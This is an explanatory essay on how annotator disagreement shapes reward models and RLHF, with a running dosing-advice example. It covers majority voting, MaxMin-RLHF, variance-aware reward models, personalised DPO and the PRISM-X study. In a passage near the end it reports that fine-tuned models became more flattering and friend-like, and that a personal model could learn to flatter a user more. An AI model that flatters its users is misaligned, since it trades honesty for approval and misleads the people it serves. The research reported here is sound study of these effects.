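Participants who supported the rejected proposal may have overlooked its risk rather than given it little weight. They judged single responses, and a single tailored message looks harmless. The danger comes from sending millions of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also notes that people may not fully evaluate safety in a brief ranking exercise. OpenAI could have described the risk to participants and asked them again. If their support had then fallen, the company and the public would have turned out to agree. Otherwise, the company would have known that it was overruling a considered view.

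Participants never validated the final proposals, as OpenAI acknowledges, so even the changes it adopted may not match what participants meant. In Coyne's terms, they gave evidence about their preferences while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. OpenAI also acknowledges doubts about whether such an automated process confers enough legitimacy.

### Which disagreements to preserve

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement during development. It can happen when a majority vote discards a minority's answers, when averaging dilutes them, or when a developer never recruits the people who would have disagreed.

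They argue that disagreement can be worth preserving even when a question has a right answer, particularly if the task is complex, uncertain or dependent on experience that few people have. In their example, one evaluator notices a privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Everyone else misses the risk, and a majority vote treats her answer as an outlier. A developer settling a dispute about perception should therefore read the dissenters' reasons before overruling them.

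But Fazelpour and Fleisher think a minority judgement should count for less if the reasons behind it turn out to be fallacious or to lack evidence. They also distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having a standpoint, which is knowledge people gain by reflecting together on the group's situation and resisting its oppression. Recruiting more annotators from a group doesn't guarantee any of them has this knowledge, so Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations.

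The same reasoning applies to what an assistant tells its users. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest a balanced presentation when competing views are equally well justified, and one that presents views in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. If nine out of ten pharmacists have good grounds for considering a dose safe, giving the tenth pharmacist's view equal space would mislead the user.

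Developers can preserve disagreement in the data and still hold the model to one standard, and for some safety questions there is a good case for a single standard. If an assistant offered a strict and a permissive setting for help with explosives, anyone planning an attack would choose the permissive one. Everyone else would be only as safe as that setting allowed, no matter how many users chose the strict one. OpenAI therefore reserves its hard rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, violations of law, and attempts to undermine the order of priority among instructions.

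The objection to hard rules is that people also disagree about safety. Li and colleagues warn that averaging out disagreement about harm can produce systems that reflect a narrow set of values. This is a good reason to keep hard rules few and limit them to serious harm, especially harm to people who had no say. Such a rule may be justified for requests for a lethal dose, but not for questions about the standard dose of a painkiller.

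Writing down the standard at least shows people what they disagree about. OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach consensus once they had described the trade-offs precisely. But employees of one company may agree more easily than the public would.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Treating a difference in values as noise makes the majority look larger than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer the dosing advice and 40%, who give danger more weight, prefer the referral. If a developer labels many such items by majority vote, with five random annotators per item, the dosing advice wins on about 68% of them. With 25 annotators per item, it wins on about 85%, so paying for more annotators per item makes the distortion worse.

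The loss is most serious when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong about statements that target a group few annotators belong to.

The opposite mistake is to treat noise as a difference in values. If everyone prefers the dosing advice but misreports that preference 15% of the time, a personal setting based on a single answer will give 15% of users a referral they don't want. Annotators may not notice such errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people failed to detect that researchers had swapped their preferences, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard metrics. A developer who relies on those metrics could therefore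 build settings around differences that don't exist.

If a developer mistakes a difference in perception for a difference in weights, they will treat a user's mistake as a preference to respect, and offer a personal setting when the user needs information. A user who overestimates the danger of a safe dose will keep getting referrals and may never learn that it is safe, while one who underestimates the danger of a harmful dose could be seriously hurt.

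A developer who mistakes a difference in weights for a difference in perception wastes effort gathering evidence that can't settle the dispute. The developer can also mistake a value judgement for expertise. If pharmacists replace the ten annotators and prefer the referral, they may do so only because they are less willing to accept risk, and the data no longer includes the users' own view of that risk.

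The wording of a task can build confusion between factual and normative questions into a dataset. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same object differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it violates a rule based on those facts. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when used for the normative judgement. Annotators who agree that a response names a dose above the usual limit may still disagree about whether the assistant should have given it, so a developer who needs to know the latter has to ask annotators that question directly.

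## Training reward models when trade-offs differ

Suppose ten annotators have seen every relevant consideration, agree about how dangerous a dose is, and still split seven to three because they weigh the danger differently. A developer who trains on their votes has to decide what effect the split should have. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% share for the dosing advice becomes a score gap of

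$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The gap would be the same if all ten preferred the dosing advice but each gave the wrong answer 30% of the time.

### How a modest majority becomes near-certain behaviour

RLHF trains a language model $\pi$ to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

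where the KL term measures how much the two models' outputs differ and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The model that maximises this objective produces responses $A$ and $B$ with the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, a score gap of 0.85 leads to odds of 7 to 3 in favor of $A$ when $\beta$ is 1, but about 4,800 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the dissenting votes were mistakes, the higher odds are an improvement, because everyone wanted $A$. If those votes came from people with opposite priorities, three users in ten will almost never get the answer they prefer.

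In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was twice as large, accuracy was 73% for the larger group and 49% for the smaller. At ten to one, it was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

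### Telling random answers from a stable split

Forced choices can also hide a lack of preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer can't use anonymous forced choices to distinguish between random answers, stable splits and hidden ties, however many votes they collect. The table applies their model to three groups that would each split 70 to 30.

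| What lies behind the split | Answers that change on a repeat | People who choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards $A$ but answers unreliably | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer $A$ and 30% always prefer $B$ | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer $A$ and 60% have no preference and guess | 30% | 60% |

In every row, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. What differs is how often annotators disagree with themselves, and Saravanan and colleagues show that this is enough to measure the stable part of the disagreement:

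$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}})$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. In the three rows, $\tau$ is 0, 0.84 and 0.24. A developer therefore needs both repeated questions, to find the stable part of the disagreement, and a "no preference" option, to find the ties.

The formula assumes that people answer the repeat afresh rather than from memory. Estimating $\tau$ for a single pair of responses with a standard error of 0.1 can require about 100 people who each judge the pair twice, so it is more realistic to estimate $\tau$ for a whole category of items, such as medical questions.

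The paper suggests asking further questions or abstaining where many people have no preference, personalising where $\tau$ is high, and averaging out the noise elsewhere. In simulations, only the combination of repeats and a tie option reliably picked the right action. But a high $\tau$ doesn't by itself justify personalising, because overlooked considerations and mistaken perceptions can also cause stable disagreement.

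### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Instead of one number, a reward model can predict a bell curve of opinion for each response, with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that an annotator prefers $A$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the observed vote shares as probable as possible. Ideally, the model would then distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate.

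Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that votes alone can't determine the means and spreads. If we multiply every mean and spread by the same factor, the fraction stays the same, and so does every predicted vote. For example, a 70% share means the fraction is about 0.52, which could come from a gap of 0.52 and a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 5.2 and a combined spread of 10. Bradley-Terry avoids the problem by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

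Their solution is to add two coarse labels to individual responses, such as whether each is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let the thresholds for these labels be $t_1$ and $t_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response passes them. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the spread and the mean are

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 2. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and spread are both 2. If 98% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is also 2, but its spread is about 1.

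In the experiments, the coarse labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from people. With labels from one DeepSeek judge, a model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. With some other training sets, the method did better than the ordinary model on both benchmarks. The ordinary models did not receive the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from information about quality in those labels rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

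A developer can use the spread to steer training away from disputed responses, for example by rewarding $r - s$ instead of $r$. Fang and colleagues found that a separate reward model gave higher ratings to responses selected using cautious scores of this kind. Subtracting the spread is sensible when a wide spread means that a response is unreliable. But it also penalises responses that people dispute because they have different priorities, and so favours answers that nobody objects to.

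A wide predicted spread isn't enough to tell us why labelers disagree. In the dosing example, all three sources of disagreement produced the same totals, so they would also produce the same mean and spread. Coarse labels would not help, because someone who overestimates the danger and someone who gives it double weight may both call the response unacceptable. A wide spread is a reason to investigate an item, though an imperfect one, since Zhang and colleagues found that models of this type detected divided items only moderately well.

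### Scoring each consideration separately

When annotators perceive the same qualities but weigh them differently, the developer can keep the weights out of the scores. The developer trains one model $r_k$ for each consideration, using ratings of that consideration alone, and combines them with explicit weights:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights can come from verdicts on pairs where the considerations conflict, or from a written policy. For the dosing question, the advice leads the referral by $2 + 4 - 4w$ points, where $w$ is the weight on danger, so the advice wins only if $w$ is below 1.5. The annotators' weights of 1 and 2 average to 1.5, which produces a tie, so somebody still has to choose the weight. But they can state that choice as a number, publish it and change it without collecting new ratings. JudgeProfile's reweighting of AI judges, described earlier, suggests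 that a few hundred labels can be enough to fit new weights for a new purpose.

The method needs more detailed ratings than most datasets contain. It also pools everyone's perceptions into one score per consideration, so it will hide a dispute about how dangerous the advice is. The developer would have to add any absolute rules separately.

### Groups of annotators and the worst-off group

If annotators fall into a few types, a developer can train one reward model per type without knowing in advance who belongs to which. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to the reward model that gives that person's votes the highest probability, retrain each model on the votes of the people assigned to it, and repeat. Suppose one model gives an annotator's three votes probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator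 is assigned to the first model.

This requires several votes from each identifiable annotator. In the paper's tests, the method sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, but GPT-4 had played each type from a written description, and real people fit types less neatly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* presents mixtures of this kind as a way to handle differences between annotators. It cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone don't identify the mixture, so rankings of three or more responses are a safer choice of data.

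Separate reward models still leave open what a single assistant should do. MaxMin-RLHF trains it to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each training step finds the group $u$ with the lowest average score and adjusts the assistant to raise that score. In the invented example below, the majority outnumbers the minority nine to one.

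| | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average over everyone | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours response 1, while MaxMin-RLHF favours response 2. In one of the paper's tests, an assistant trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. When the assistant was trained on a single reward model, with one group outnumbering the other ten to one, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

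In another of the paper's experiments, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The assistant could satisfy both groups because each was indifferent to what the other wanted, but the two sides of the dosing dispute have no such easy compromise.

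The objective itself is also a problem because it compares scores between groups, and Bradley-Terry scores have meaning only relative to other scores from the same group. With 3 added to each, the minority's scores would fit its votes just as well. But its scores in the table would become 4, 6 and 7, and MaxMin-RLHF would switch to response 1, although nobody's preferences had changed. The groups' scores need a common reference point, and coarse labels such as "acceptable" could provide one if both groups mean the same thing by them.

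Even when scores are comparable, protecting the worst-off group makes sense only if its position deserves protection. Otherwise, a small group that wrongly believes a safe dose is dangerous would decide the answer for everyone.

### A model for each person

A developer can go further and fit a model to each annotator. The version that researchers have tested most directly on people builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability as its score. With a personal input $u$, that score is

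$$s(y \mid u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Personalised DPO then maximises

$$\alpha \log \sigma\big(s(y^+ \mid u) - s(y^- \mid u)\big) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(s(y^+ \mid u_0) - s(y^- \mid u_0)\big)$$

averaged over all votes, where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $u_0$ is a generic user. The first term fits the person who voted and the second fits people in general, which gives the model something to fall back on for newcomers. Each personal input is a blend of patterns shared by all users, so the training has to learn only how much of each pattern a person needs.

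| Approach | Data it needs | Disagreement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Votes | Slips around a shared preference |
| Mean and spread | Votes and coarse quality labels | Any kind, but only to flag disputed responses |
| Separate scores | Ratings of each consideration, and verdicts on conflicts or a stated policy | Different weights on qualities that people perceive alike |
| Mixture of groups | Several verdicts from each annotator, ideally rankings | Stable differences that fall into a few types |
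| Worst-off group | The same, with scores that are comparable across groups | Different weights when everyone must share one assistant |
| Personal model | Many verdicts from each person | Different weights when the user bears the consequences |

None of these methods corrects a mistaken perception or supplies an overlooked consideration, so the developer should deal with those before training.

### How annotation choices changed model behaviour

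Choices made before training can matter as much as the objective. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new responses.

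On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Because participants rated individual qualities of each response, these differences reflect how people perceive a response or use the scale rather than how they weigh those qualities against each other. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so training on their ratings pushes a model less toward greater emotional awareness.

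The treatment of disagreement had larger effects. The table shows how much training lowered the toxicity score, compared with no fine-tuning.

| What the researchers did with differing ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Took the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | 0.039 |

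Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Averaging the ratings casts doubt on this, because it erases the disagreement and still worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Both methods may have done well because they use all the information people gave. Requiring unanimity did worst, but people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so this method discarded most of the data. A less toxic model is also not necessarily more faithful to the people who disagreed.

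Training on finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues made the coarser scales by merging the five-point answers, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The comparison therefore shows the effect of discarding detail, not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

The researchers also trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together by pooling the two sets of comparisons. This reduced toxicity by only 0.159, compared with 0.243 for training on toxicity alone, and improved emotional awareness no more than training on that quality alone. When the comparisons are pooled, the mix of examples sets the trade-off between the two qualities, rather than weights that someone chose explicitly.

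### What personal fine-tuning added for 530 people

The best test of personal models so far is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited participants in the PRISM dataset back after two years. Of the 530 people from 52 countries who returned, 92.0% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM votes, and the third was trained with personalised DPO. The fourth was a Llama model that received a description of the participant in its prompt but no extra training.

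| Model | Share of first responses that participants liked best | Rating compared with the ordinary model, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's votes. Personal data added about 1.5 points to the ratings. After a full conversation, participants did not rank either fine-tuned model first significantly more often than the other.

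Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain, since so many people stood by their earlier statements. But people can easily agree with a general description of their own views, so their agreement doesn't show that they would repeat their old verdicts.

A better explanation is that people share many preferences. The odds that a participant chose a first response rose by 57% for every extra 100 characters, and both fine-tuned models wrote longer responses than the ordinary model. Participants also preferred specific answers. A pooled model can learn these preferences without information about who is asking. When the researchers accounted for length, the pooled model's advantage over the ordinary model shrank more than the personal model's. The personal model kept an advantage on every measure, so length can't explain everything it learned.

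The shortage of data matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants' weights differ, but that most people's histories are too short to recover them, so personal training had little data to learn from. Inconsistent answers add to the difficulty, since participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials.

Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason. People may return to the same topics in the same style, so a pooled model can infer from the question what this kind of user likes. The pooled model would then already be partly personalized.

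These explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't separate them. Collecting a few hundred verdicts per person, on pairs where considerations conflict, would test whether too little data is the main limit. Participants could also try a model tuned to a stranger's preferences. If they liked it as much as their own, the extra 1.5 points would come from the training method rather than from their preferences.

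A model trained on votes can also learn traits that people would not ask for. The fine-tuned models were more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated responses with these traits higher even when length was held constant. A personal model could learn that someone responds well to flattery and flatter them more. With separate scores, a developer could measure flattery and set its weight to zero.

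The study also gives a reason to be cautious about results from simulated annotators, such as those for MaxMin-RLHF. When GPT-4o played each participant and read the same conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models fairly well, so simulation may be adequate for estimating average preferences but is much weaker at predicting individual ones.

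### Several acceptable answers, or a population's mix of answers

A developer can have annotators accept or reject each response separately, and can then reward every acceptable response equally instead of training the model towards one winning answer. The model can then give any of the acceptable responses, or describe several in one reply.

*Hidden Consensus* collected judgements of this kind from 20 people in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three of them judged three responses. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking a single winner would have discarded an acceptable answer. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore evidence that people often accept more than one answer, but not that each answer reflects a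 distinct point of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, and some did reflect coherent local or practical perspectives.

The paper's leading example is a question about Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A good reply can give both dates and explain the difference.

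The other alternative is to match how often people give each answer. If $P(a \mid x)$ is the share of a population that gives answer $a$ to question $x$, and $Q(a \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving it, training minimises

$$-\sum_a P(a \mid x) \log Q(a \mid x)$$

which is lowest when the two distributions are the same. This requires survey results for many questions, from a sample that represents the population. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American opinion surveys. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. The untrained model averaged 0.22 across the dataset, and simply making its answers less confident reduced this to 0.17. The side effects were hard to predict. A model trained to match answers from the game show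 *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

Matching a population's distribution of preferences is useful for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to advise an individual. If 70% of people prefer the dosing advice and 30% prefer the referral, the model gives each user one or the other at random, regardless of that user's priorities. When the user is able to choose, showing several acceptable answers is a better fit.

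Neither approach is right when the dispute is factual. If 30% of annotators wrongly believe that a safe dose is dangerous, a model that gives answers in the same proportions will mislead 30% of users. A model that presents both beliefs as acceptable will leave every user unsure about something a pharmacist could answer. The two Malaysian dates are a different case because each correctly answers a slightly different question. Where the evidence about a dose is uncertain, the model should describe that uncertainty, which may be unrelated to how the annotators voted.
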